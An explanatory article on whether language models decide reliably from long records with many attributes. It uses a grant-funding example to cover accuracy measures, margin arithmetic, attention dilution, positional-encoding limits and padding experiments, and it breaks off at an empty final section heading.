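# How reliably language models make decisions from long records with many attributes

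## What the task is and how reliability is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write replies to requests. Most people know these models as chatbots, but organisations also use them to make decisions about individual cases or to advise the person who decides. An employer may use a model to assess from a résumé whether an applicant merits an interview, and an insurer may use one to assess whether a policy covers a claim. In each case, the model produces one judgement from many separate facts.

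The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses a language model to score the research funding proposals it receives, and two human experts quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and both experts judge it weak, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026).

### A grant application with twenty attributes

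Suppose a funder gives a model one application and asks whether to fund it. The application has twenty attributes, which are pieces of information that may be relevant to the decision. Eight are facts about eligibility, such as the sum requested, the length of the project and the years since the applicant's doctorate. The other twelve are scores from 1 to 6 for qualities such as the importance of the question and the feasibility of the plan. The twenty attributes together make up the record, which describes this one case. The options are the answers the model chooses from. Here they are "fund" and "reject", but if the model had to pick the best of thirty applications, the options would be the applications themselves.

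The funder is invented, but the number of attributes is realistic. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. Those councils list six main criteria (vision, approach, data management, the team's capability, ethics and cost), most of which break down into several further questions.

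Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, or about 400 tokens a page, so a ten-page application is about 4,000 tokens long. Input length is the number of tokens the model receives, whether or not they matter to the decision. Load is the number of attributes, rules or options that the model must use to decide correctly. If the funder's rules concern only the eight eligibility facts, the load is eight attributes. If the applicant attaches a forty-page history of the host university, the input length rises from 4,000 tokens to 20,000, but the load stays the same. Text that lengthens the input without changing the decision is called padding.

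The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its own reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Up to 922,000 of those can be input, enough for about 230 of these ten-page applications. Even when the text fits, accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*. Inputs can also still exceed the windows of some small models. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) includes a test with 150 options, 24 of which fell past one model's limit of 512 tokens, and the model rejected the question.

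### From reading to choosing

A decision about the application takes several steps, and the model can fail at any of them. It has to find the sum requested, which may be on page seven, while page two gives the total cost of the project. It has to read the value correctly, as £480,000 and not £48,000. It then applies a rule to the value (say, that no request may exceed £500,000), combines the result with the results for the other attributes, and chooses an option. If a test records only the final answer, we can't distinguish a model that misreads documents from one that reads them correctly but makes mistakes when combining the results.

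Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, divide the reading part more finely. Their software first checks whether the text describes an object of the relevant kind, then identifies which of its fields the text mentions, and then extracts their values. The authors work for xmemory, which sells such software, but the distinction is still useful because reporting that an application gives no start date is a different task from copying the date out.

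The later steps can be described in terms from the psychology of choice. *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1986) broke decisions between job candidates into elementary operations: reading a value, multiplying, adding, comparing and eliminating. The number of each operation needed depends on the decision rule.

### Two kinds of rule

Under an all-conditions rule, the funder sets a cutoff for each attribute and rejects any application that misses even one. Decision theorists call such rules non-compensatory because strength in one attribute cannot make up for weakness in another (*The Homogeneous MADM Methods*).

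A weighted sum is compensatory. The funder gives each attribute a weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the products:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

where x₁ to x₁₂ are the twelve scores and w₁ to w₁₂ their weights. The application succeeds if the total reaches a threshold, or if it beats the totals of its competitors. Here a brilliant question can rescue a mediocre plan.

Real schemes often use both. In Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, experts score a proposal out of five on excellence, impact and implementation. Each score must be at least 3 and the total at least 10, according to ISED's *Horizon Europe proposal evaluation process*, a guide from the Canadian government's innovation department. A proposal scoring 5, 5 and 2 therefore fails despite its total of 12, and one scoring 3, 3 and 3 fails because its total is only 9. Scores are normally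 unweighted, and Europe's Rail's *Evaluation Form CSA* (2025) uses any weights only to rank proposals, not to decide whether they pass the thresholds.

The two kinds of rule require different amounts of work. For a weighted sum over four candidates with three attributes each, Bettman and colleagues counted 24 reads (counting a weight or score each time it is needed), 12 multiplications, 8 additions and 3 comparisons. By the same method, thirty applications with twelve scores each require 720 reads, 360 multiplications, 330 additions and 29 comparisons. These counts depend only on the size of the problem. Under an all-conditions rule, the work also depends on the values, because an application can be rejected as soon as it misses the first cutoff but must be checked against all eight cutoffs to pass.

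People find this hard too. In pilot studies for the 1986 experiment, participants found it extremely difficult to handle more than four attributes, particularly under the weighted sum. The experiment used at most four attributes and six candidates, yet seven trained adults still picked the wrong candidate in 11.4% of trials. The step counts describe the task, and a language model may reach an answer without following those steps.

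How much one mistake matters depends on the margin, which is how far a case lies from the point at which the correct decision would change. A Horizon Europe proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 3 has no margin, because losing one point on any score would make it fail. A proposal with three 5s would still pass if the model misread one score by two points. Similarly, if an application misses four cutoffs, the model will correctly reject it even if it misreads one of them.

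### Three ways for a task to get long

The funder's task can grow by adding irrelevant text, relevant attributes or options. In practice, these tend to increase together. Suppose an experimenter gives a model ten applications to choose from, then a hundred, and accuracy drops. The input is now ten times as long, with ten times as many options and 2,000 attribute values instead of 200. The experiment can't show which of these changes caused the drop.

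Separating the causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed. Padding the input with irrelevant text changes only its length. Changing the funder's instructions so that all twenty attributes count, instead of just eight, raises the load without adding text. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) raised the number of options from 5 to 160. In a separate control, they kept the options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. The extra text alone did not reproduce the losses that came with extra options. Their explanation is that most research on long inputs concerns finding a piece of information, whereas choosing among many candidates also requires comparing them. The control does not test the effect of adding attributes, which needs a separate experiment.

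### The measures

Per-attribute accuracy is the share of single attributes, or of single questions about them, that the model gets right. Joint accuracy is the share of records on which every required answer is right. Petrov and colleagues insist on joint accuracy because one wrong required field can make a record unusable. They calculate that with 97% accuracy on each of twenty fields, only about 54% of records are entirely correct. Both figures can differ from the share of correct decisions, because a model can misread an attribute and still decide correctly if the margin is large, or read all twenty correctly and then misapply the rule.

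Consistency is whether a model does the same thing when it gets the same input again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a model can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and runs differed even where the researchers had set it to zero. They attribute this variation to causes such as hardware rounding and server load.

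A funder that wants to send doubtful cases to a human also needs to know how far to trust the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. But a model that decides 70% of applications correctly and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to check.

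The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Take two applications:

- On application A the model states 0.9 and is right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- On application B the model states 0.9 and is wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

The score is the mean of the two, 0.41. A model that said 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so this one would have done better to admit that it had no idea. Had it stated 0.6 on application B, its score would have been 0.185, with exactly the same decisions. (Rabanser and colleagues report one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better.)

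Researchers get the stated probability in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its own confidence after finishing a task. A decision model is built to return probabilities over fixed options instead of text, so it supplies the number directly, but that number can still be unreliable. *Benchmarking System One decision models* varied the number of options from 5 to 150 on the same 600 requests, and concluded that a model can stay accurate with many options even when its confidence no longer indicates whether its answer is right.

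### What counts as the right answer

All of these measures except consistency require a correct answer. A spreadsheet can compute that answer if the funder has written down its cutoffs and weights and nobody disputes the values. Such tasks give the clearest evidence about the effects of length and load, because any answer that differs from the spreadsheet's is the model's error.

Often the only standard is what human experts decided, and experts disagree. In the British grant data, reviewers' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.24 with each other, on a scale where 1 means that two people put the applications in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.19 with individual reviewers. That is only slightly worse than one reviewer does at predicting another, though it would be a very poor result against a perfect standard.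 The models saw only two sections of each application, so Thelwall and colleagues regard their figures as conservative. A low score against human labels reflects both the model's errors and the reviewers' disagreement, and the score alone can't be used to tell how much comes from each.

Choices based purely on preference have no correct answer. In *Information sources and congruency modulate preference-based decision-making processes*, Ozkan and Zhang (2024) had 52 people rate foods and then choose between groups of them. A choice counted as accurate if the person picked the group they had rated higher. With four foods in each group instead of two, people chose more slowly and agreed less often with their own ratings, even though all the foods within a group had the same rating. Similarly, a language model that picks a product for a buyer who has stated no priorities can be tested only on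 whether it picks the same product again, including when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and whether its choices are consistent with each other.

### Size, generation and reasoning effort

Claims that "better models" handle long records well can use "better" in three different senses. One is size, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Gemma 3 is easy to compare by size because it comes in versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Commercial models are harder to compare this way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes model tiers by intelligence, speed and cost, and a tier is at best a stand-in for size.

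A model's generation is its release within a family. OpenAI's range includes GPT-6 Astra at the top and GPT-6.1 Sol below it, so comparing the two changes both tier and generation. Larger models are also not better on every measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text a model may write for itself before it answers. The user can change it with each request to the same model. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", with defaults that differ between models, and some recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, do not accept "none". If a test leaves every model on its default, an improvement attributed to a new generation may therefore have come from more reasoning. The hidden text can run from a few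 hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and it takes up space in the context window alongside the record.

In the British grant study, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, ranked the applications less well than Gemma 3 27B did. This is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the models come from different developers and the reasoning models received only one of the two sets of instructions, since they ran slowly. A better test would be to compare one model's rankings of the same applications at several levels of reasoning effort.

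## What calculation predicts about errors and length

Suppose a model reads each attribute of a grant application correctly 97% of the time. We can partly calculate how often it then makes the right decision from the load, the funder's rule and the margin. Whether its accuracy stays at 97% on longer inputs depends on how language models work internally. Theorists have recently proved several limits on those workings, but mostly for simplified models, so the proofs are most useful as a source of predictions that experiments can check.

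### From single answers to whole records

If a record requires m answers, the chance that all of them are right is a product:

P(all correct) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Here q₁ is the chance that the first answer is right, and each later q is the chance that an answer is right given that all the answers before it were. The equation holds however the errors are related. Petrov and colleagues use this form because a language model writes its answers in order, and each answer depends on the text before it.

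If the errors are independent and equally likely for every attribute, every q equals the per-attribute accuracy p, and the product becomes pᵐ. With p = 0.97, this gives the earlier figure of 54% for twenty attributes, and 5% for a hundred. To get 90% of twenty-attribute records entirely right, a model would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each attribute.

Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose one application in ten is a poor scan on which the model reads only 79% of attributes correctly, while it reads 99% correctly on the rest. Average accuracy per attribute is still 97%, but joint accuracy rises to 74%, because many of the errors fall in records that already contain another error. With an average of 97% over twenty attributes, joint accuracy can be anywhere from 40% (if no record contains more than one error) to 97% (if all the errors fall in the same 3% of records). Joint accuracy therefore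 has to be measured, and pᵐ is a baseline to compare it with.

Petrov and colleagues describe another reason errors cluster: once a model has written a wrong value, it works from text that includes that value and may choose later values to fit. They propose checking each field and retrying the ones that fail, and they calculate that allowing two attempts per field raises the 54% to 98%. This assumes that the check catches every error and that the second attempt is independent of the first. A format check can catch a missing date but not £48,000 in place of £480,000, and a model that misread a confusing table once may well misread it the same way again.

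### When a misreading changes the decision

To see how far a margin protects a decision from misreadings, take 21 yes/no attributes with equal weights, where the majority decides, and let the model misread each one independently 3% of the time. It reads only about 53% of records without error. How often it decides wrongly depends on the true split:

| True split | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 11 to 10 | 22% |
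| 12 to 9 | 3.8% |
| 13 to 8 | 0.5% |
| 16 to 5 | 0.0004% (about 4 in a million) |

In the 11 to 10 case, misreading one of the eleven is enough to reverse the decision. The error rate is still well below 47%, because misreading one of the ten only widens the margin, and errors in opposite directions cancel. In the 16 to 5 case, at least six of the sixteen must be misread to reverse the decision. Under a weighted sum, then, reliability depends mainly on the margin. With the same per-attribute accuracy, a model would score 78% on a test of 11 to 10 cases and almost 100% on a test of 16 to 5 cases.

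Clustered errors increase the error rate here, although they improved joint accuracy. If the 3% average comes from the mixture of good and poor scans above, the error rate in the 16 to 5 case rises from 4 in a million to about 1 in 200. Nearly all of those errors come from the poor scans, where six misreadings in one record are no longer extremely unlikely.

An all-conditions rule offers no such protection to applications that deserve to pass. Suppose the funder has eight cutoffs and each misreading puts a value on the wrong side of its cutoff. An eligible application passes only if the model reads all eight correctly, so the model wrongly rejects 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22% of eligible applications. It wrongly passes an application that misses one cutoff only 2.4% of the time, and one that misses four less than once in a million. Long lists of conditions therefore make a slightly inaccurate model too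 strict. (If the values lie far from their cutoffs, fewer misreadings matter and all these rates fall.)

### How attention works

So far p has been a fixed number. To see why it might fall as the input grows, it helps to know how a model finds a value in a text. Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and what the model has gathered about its context. Components called attention heads move information between these vectors. When the model reaches the end of the prompt and needs the sum requested, a head goes through four steps:

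1. It computes a query vector from the last token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token so far.
2. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is that token's score, which is high if the key matches the query.
3. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This operation, called softmax, produces weights that are all positive and add up to 1.
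4. It multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. The sum is what the head passes on.

Because the weights add up to 1, tokens compete for them. If one relevant token scores Δ above n others that all score the same, its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 8, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.75 among 1,000 others, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.03 among 100,000. Researchers call this decline dilution or dispersion. To keep the weight constant, Δ must rise by about 2.3 each time n grows tenfold, so a weight of 0.75 among 100,000 others requires a Δ of 12.6.

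The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the other tokens score the same. If 100,000 tokens of padding each score 14 below the relevant token, together they receive only 8% of the weight. Ten near-copies of the relevant token that each score 1 below it receive 79%. The formula predicts that a long history of the host university will interfere little with finding the sum requested, while a few other sums of money in the same application could interfere a lot.

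The number of tokens a decision needs also matters. If twelve tokens each score 8 above 10,000 others, each gets an attention weight of 0.065, compared with 0.23 if only one token scored that high. The head then passes on roughly an average of the twelve values. That might be enough for an equally weighted total, but not for checking each value against its own cutoff, so the model would need other heads or further steps.

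### Must attention flatten as inputs grow?

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every token's attention weight must approach zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. A head's spread, δ, is the gap between its highest and lowest scores. Each of the n terms in the softmax total is at least e raised to the lowest score, so no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n. A transformer has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so the spread stays below a fixed limit however long the text is, and e^δ/n approaches zero.

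The length at which this matters depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, had an average spread of 5.7. At that length, a head with that spread can give one token at most about 7% of its attention. But the largest spreads were 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. If a spread of 14.8 held at greater lengths, a head could in the best case put half its attention on one token among 2.6 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out sharp attention at the million-token lengths that current models accept.

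The theory predicts that an attention head trained on small problems will lose focus on large ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Some of this drop may instead occur because the second-largest item tends to be closer to the largest when there are more items. Similarly, a funder's two best applications tend to be closer in quality when there are a hundred applications than when there are ten.

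Later papers differ on how fast scores must sharpen to compensate for greater length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which all tokens are about equally similar to each other, and multiplies every score by a factor that grows with length. The critical rate of growth is proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens. If the factor is too small, each token spreads its attention almost evenly, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself.

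*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) treats the scores of the competing tokens as random draws from a bell curve. The relevant token's lead then has to grow only with the square root of log N, where N is the number of tokens that could plausibly compete with it, not the length of the text. The paper's limit on accuracy has the same form as pᵐ, because every competitor is another chance of error. If each competitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring high enough to take over, the relevant token wins against 1,000 competitors 90% of the time and against 10,000 competitors 37% of the time.

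Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, argue that the right rate depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score, and that the earlier results follow from different assumptions about that count. In their tests, the best factor for Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its trained length grew as log n raised to a power of 2 to 2.5, while the factor that a small model learned from scratch grew as log n raised to a power of only 0.4 to 0.5. These are different measurements, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but neither supports a universal log n rule.

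*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested the dilution formula more directly. Five small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) had to recall a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from inputs filled with either neutral text or similar statements. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or more up to 32,000 tokens with neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% with similar statements. The share of attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while input length explained only 2% to 8%. Liu also disputes an earlier experiment that hid the added tokens from the model and still found a loss.

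The result for neutral text is strong evidence that length alone does little harm to simple lookups, at least in these models. The result for similar statements is weaker than it looks, because most of the harm came from statements that gave the same river a different code. Nothing in the text marks one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. When the similar statements concerned other things, accuracy was 97% to 100%, though Liu could measure this only up to 2,048 tokens. In those answerable cases, attention explained 2% to 10% of the variation. A record that gives two different totals for the project budget resembles the conflicting codes, while thirty applications that each state their own budget are more like the similar statements about other things.

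### Losing information on the way to the answer

A transformer predicts the next token from a single vector, the last token's vector at the final layer. Even after the model finds the right token, that token's information still has to reach this vector. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied what information can be lost on the way.

A mathematical proof shows that two different inputs can produce almost the same final vector. Suppose one input is a long sequence and the other is the same sequence with its last token repeated once. If information about position fades with distance, their final vectors get closer as the sequence grows. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so at some length the two vectors become identical and the model can't answer differently. In Gemma 7B, the vectors for strings of ones were nearly indistinguishable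 at about 50 digits, but adding a comma after every third digit kept them apart. This predicts that models will struggle with long, repetitive inputs, that lower numerical precision will make this worse, and that varied text or separators will help. A table with hundreds of rows marked "yes" is therefore more at risk than a varied résumé.

Early tokens can influence a model's answer through more routes than later ones, because information flows only forwards through the text. With two layers of attention, the first of five tokens has five possible routes to the last one, while the fifth has only one. Barbero and colleagues proved that a token's influence can't exceed a sum over all its routes, in which each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. This gives early tokens an advantage. Models also learn to favour recent text, and together the two effects would explain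 why they often find facts more easily near the start or end of an input than in the middle. But the proof gives only an upper limit on influence, and it treats the attention weights as independent of the input, whereas a real model computes them from the input.

Softmax also makes counting hard. A weighted average of three yeses and three noes is the same as one of five yeses and five noes, so a head that averages them can pass on the proportion but not the number. Barbero and colleagues proved that a transformer with no information about position or order can't count. Real models have that information, but when asked to count long strings of ones, Google's Gemini 1.5 often answered 100 whatever the true number. The average is enough to work out the total for a record with a fixed set of twelve scores, but a rule such as "reject if the applicant has more than three late reports" requires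 a count.

Some features of trained models seem to limit these losses. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, even when it carries no useful information. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn this because it lets a head change almost nothing when it has nothing to add, which keeps the tokens' vectors from blending together. So low attention on a fact in one head doesn't mean the model has lost it. Depth causes another problem, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). At any input length, each layer adds its output to a running total that tends to grow, so an early layer's output makes up a shrinking share of the input to later layers.

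### Positions beyond the trained length

A model also needs information about the order of its tokens, for example to match a value to the label before it. Most models with downloadable weights use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors by an angle proportional to the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. The pairs rotate at different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with settings like those of Meta's Llama 3, in which the fastest pair makes more than 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one.

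If an input is longer than any in the model's training, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the scores become erratic, as *Jet-Long* (2026) explains. This theory predicts that performance will drop sharply just past the trained length, and recover if engineers slow the rotations enough to keep the angles within the trained range. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports such a recovery, without retraining, for two models beyond 8,000 tokens. The recovery was weaker at greater lengths, and small on a task that required following a chain of variables.

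Unfamiliar angles are not the only problem. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a model with badly chosen rotation speeds can still predict ordinary text when it can no longer retrieve facts from far back. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, slowing the rotations works when the distances between related parts of a text grow with its length, and can fail when they don't. Forms may be a case where it fails, because a value usually comes right after its label, however long the form is.

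*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the input grows, attention based on RoPE stops favouring nearby tokens, and that a token which outscores another at one position may score lower at a different one. The analysis depends only on length, so it predicts harm from any padding, while the dilution formula predicts harm only from padding that competes with the evidence. Liu's results with neutral text favour the dilution formula for simple lookups up to 32,000 tokens.

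Which of the two theories applies may depend on the task. Wu and colleagues examined the internal scores of two 8-billion-parameter models on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were mostly vulnerable to changes in which token scored higher, while retrieval tasks involving several similar facts were mostly vulnerable to confusion between neighbouring positions. Strengthening the fast rotations helps the model distinguish neighbouring positions but makes the ranking of tokens less stable, so no single adjustment suits every task. Adjusting the rotations separately for each task setting improved results by up to 20 percentage points on one model and 25 on the other. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best of several adjustments using the same examples on which they reported the results. Even then, more than a third of the task settings did not improve.

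The problem of unfamiliar angles rarely arises with a single record. A ten-page application is well within the length that current large models are trained on, so errors on it need another explanation.

### How models can escape the limits

The dilution formula describes one head in one layer, but a real model has many of both, so it can work in stages. Some heads could gather the key facts of each application at its last token, and a later layer could then compare these thirty summaries instead of 120,000 tokens. With Δ = 8, the best of the thirty would get 99% of the attention weight. Whether a model learns to do this has to be tested. Heads that attend only to nearby text can also avoid dilution, although Veličković and colleagues caution that even these can fail when given more tokens than in training.

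Another remedy is to sharpen the scores. Veličković and colleagues did this by adjusting the softmax whenever attention was too evenly spread, which raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384 items. The gains are small partly because sharpening favours the token with the highest score, even if it is the wrong one. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so the lead that a relevant token needs no longer grows with length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which attributes failures to find documents among millions of tokens to dispersion, also tests the simpler approach of scoring whole documents first and letting the model attend only to a shortlist. However, the shortlist may leave out the document that matters.

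Anyone can have a model reason in writing without changing the model itself, but Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, doubt that this prevents errors on long inputs. They proved that a token of written reasoning can carry no more of a fact than the share of attention it gives to that fact. Writing more therefore doesn't recover the evidence if every token gives it too little attention. They gave Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters bank logs of 25 to 500 transactions with one planted error. Accuracy fell sharply as the logs grew, and reasoning helped with short logs but hardly at all with long ones. Briefly retraining the model on each new input, changing only the part that produces queries, did help. On two collections of long-document tasks, this raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter model by 12.6 and 14.1 points.

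Bansal and colleagues attribute the fall to length, but a model looking for an error in a log has to check every transaction, so longer logs also required more checks. Their proof also leaves room for written reasoning to help, because each token that a model writes has its own query. After the words "Sum requested:", that query may match the right line of the application far better than a query for the final verdict would. The model can then copy the value and decide from a short list of copied values. This replaces one diluted search with twenty separate lookups, each with its own chance of error, and the arithmetic of pᵐ and margins applies to the list. If this account is right, reasoning should help most when the rule names the attributes to look up, and least when the model has to discover which attributes matter.

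## Experiments that lengthen the input and keep the decision the same

The most direct way to test whether length harms accuracy is to ask the same question with and without added text that has no bearing on the answer. The funder would give the model the same ten-page application with and without the forty-page history of the host university. The load and the right answer stay the same, so any systematic change in accuracy must come from the padding. It is harder to tell which property of the padding is responsible, because added text brings its own content and can push the evidence further from the question.

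Two earlier studies shaped these experiments. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on where the evidence was in the input and was lowest when it was in the middle, which researchers now call the lost-in-the-middle effect. In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy and colleagues padded reasoning problems with irrelevant text and found that accuracy fell even when the input was still fairly short. Neither study shows whether a model fails to find the evidence or finds it and misuses it.

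### Good copying, bad answers

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two failures. They split each problem into evidence and a question. The evidence went at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, the question went at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of padding went in between. They used four tasks:

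- **Variable sum:** the evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- **GSM8K:** the evidence is a school mathematics problem with some worked steps, and the question asks for the result.
- **MMLU:** the evidence is the text of an exam question, and the four answer options come after the padding.
- **HumanEval:** the evidence describes a computer function, and the model has to write it.

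In separate runs, the researchers told the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. The table shows the results for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham as padding.

| Task | Llama, correct answers | Llama, exact copies | Mistral, correct answers | Mistral, exact copies |
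|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sum | 96% → 11% | 100% → 83% | 68% → 2% | 100% → 99% |
| GSM8K | 88% → 76% | 99% → 89% | 71% → 36% | 95% → 85% |
| MMLU | 63% → 39% | 97% → 97% | 54% → 34% | 97% → 69% |
| HumanEval | 57% → 10% | 100% → 89% | 35% → 0% | 82% → 91% |

The clearest case is Llama on MMLU. With padding, it copied 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, the same number as without padding, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. (The paper reports the drop as "24.2%", but the relative fall is 38%.) Guessing would score 25%. Mistral's MMLU result is less informative because its copying also got worse.

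The copying runs show that a model can find the evidence when instructed to copy it, but not that it finds the evidence while answering. The MMLU prompt allowed only the number of the correct option as an answer, so the model couldn't write the evidence down first. That restriction doesn't explain all the losses, because some of the worst were on the variable-sum task, where the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. For the funder, this means a test of extraction can't replace a test of decisions, since a model that extracts every value correctly from a long file may still make the wrong decision about it.

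### Essays, blank space and hidden tokens

Essays might do harm through what they say, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker kinds of padding. First they replaced the essays with whitespace. Then they moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, so that the question came straight after the evidence. Finally they masked the padding: the model could not attend to it at all, but the evidence and the question kept positions 30,000 tokens apart. These are Llama's losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

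| Padding | Variable sum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Whitespace between them | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Whitespace before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked tokens between them | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Whitespace carries no information, so the model can't have mistaken part of it for evidence. Accuracy still fell when the evidence and the question were adjacent, so the distance between them can't be the whole cause. Masked tokens receive no attention, so masked padding can't dilute the model's attention to the evidence, yet Mistral still lost 8 to 34 points of accuracy on every task with masking. Du and colleagues concluded that length by itself lowers accuracy.

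That conclusion is too strong, because masking and whitespace each introduce a problem of their own. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other small models and again found losses, of 11 to 18 points. But Liu also masked the neutral padding in the lookup task described earlier. Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost always right with 32,000 tokens of that padding visible, but only about half the time when the padding was masked. Since the visible padding did almost no harm, the masking itself must have caused the drop. Liu attributes it to the long gap that masking leaves between positions, which never occurs in training. In a model with rotary positions, such as Llama, masked tokens can affect the answer only by changing the distances between visible tokens, so the loss from masking must come from those distances.

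Whitespace may not be a neutral filler either. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of whitespace. The proof by Barbero and colleagues also predicts trouble on repetitive input such as thousands of identical blanks.

There is good evidence that small models reason worse when the input contains a lot of padding, but not that the length of ordinary text is the cause. Liu did not test MMLU with visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens, so we don't know whether 30,000 tokens of such text would make these models reason worse.

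### Small losses in the closed models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models, using only whitespace to lengthen the input. They did not run the copying test on these models, which sometimes refused to recite the evidence from a long input.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got every variable sum right at every length. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, it lost 1.0 point on MMLU, 3.1 on HumanEval and 7.0 on GSM8K. Google's Gemini 2.0 also got every sum right, lost 1.8 points on HumanEval and 3.9 on MMLU, and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the smallest changes could be chance. GPT-4o's 3.1-point loss on HumanEval, for example, is five of 164 problems. Its loss on GSM8K is less likely to be chance because it lost at least 7 points at all three lengths tested.

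The results for Anthropic's Claude need more caution. The paper calls the model Claude 3.5 in its table of results and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text. Its MMLU score falls from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to return an answer in the required form. Its variable-sum scores are identical to its HumanEval scores at every length. This is probably a copying mistake, since the baseline of 90.2% corresponds to 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, whereas the other models' variable-sum scores are all whole percentages. It is safest to ignore Claude's variable-sum scores. Its loss of 6.0 points on GSM8K looks more plausible.

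### What the surrounding text contains

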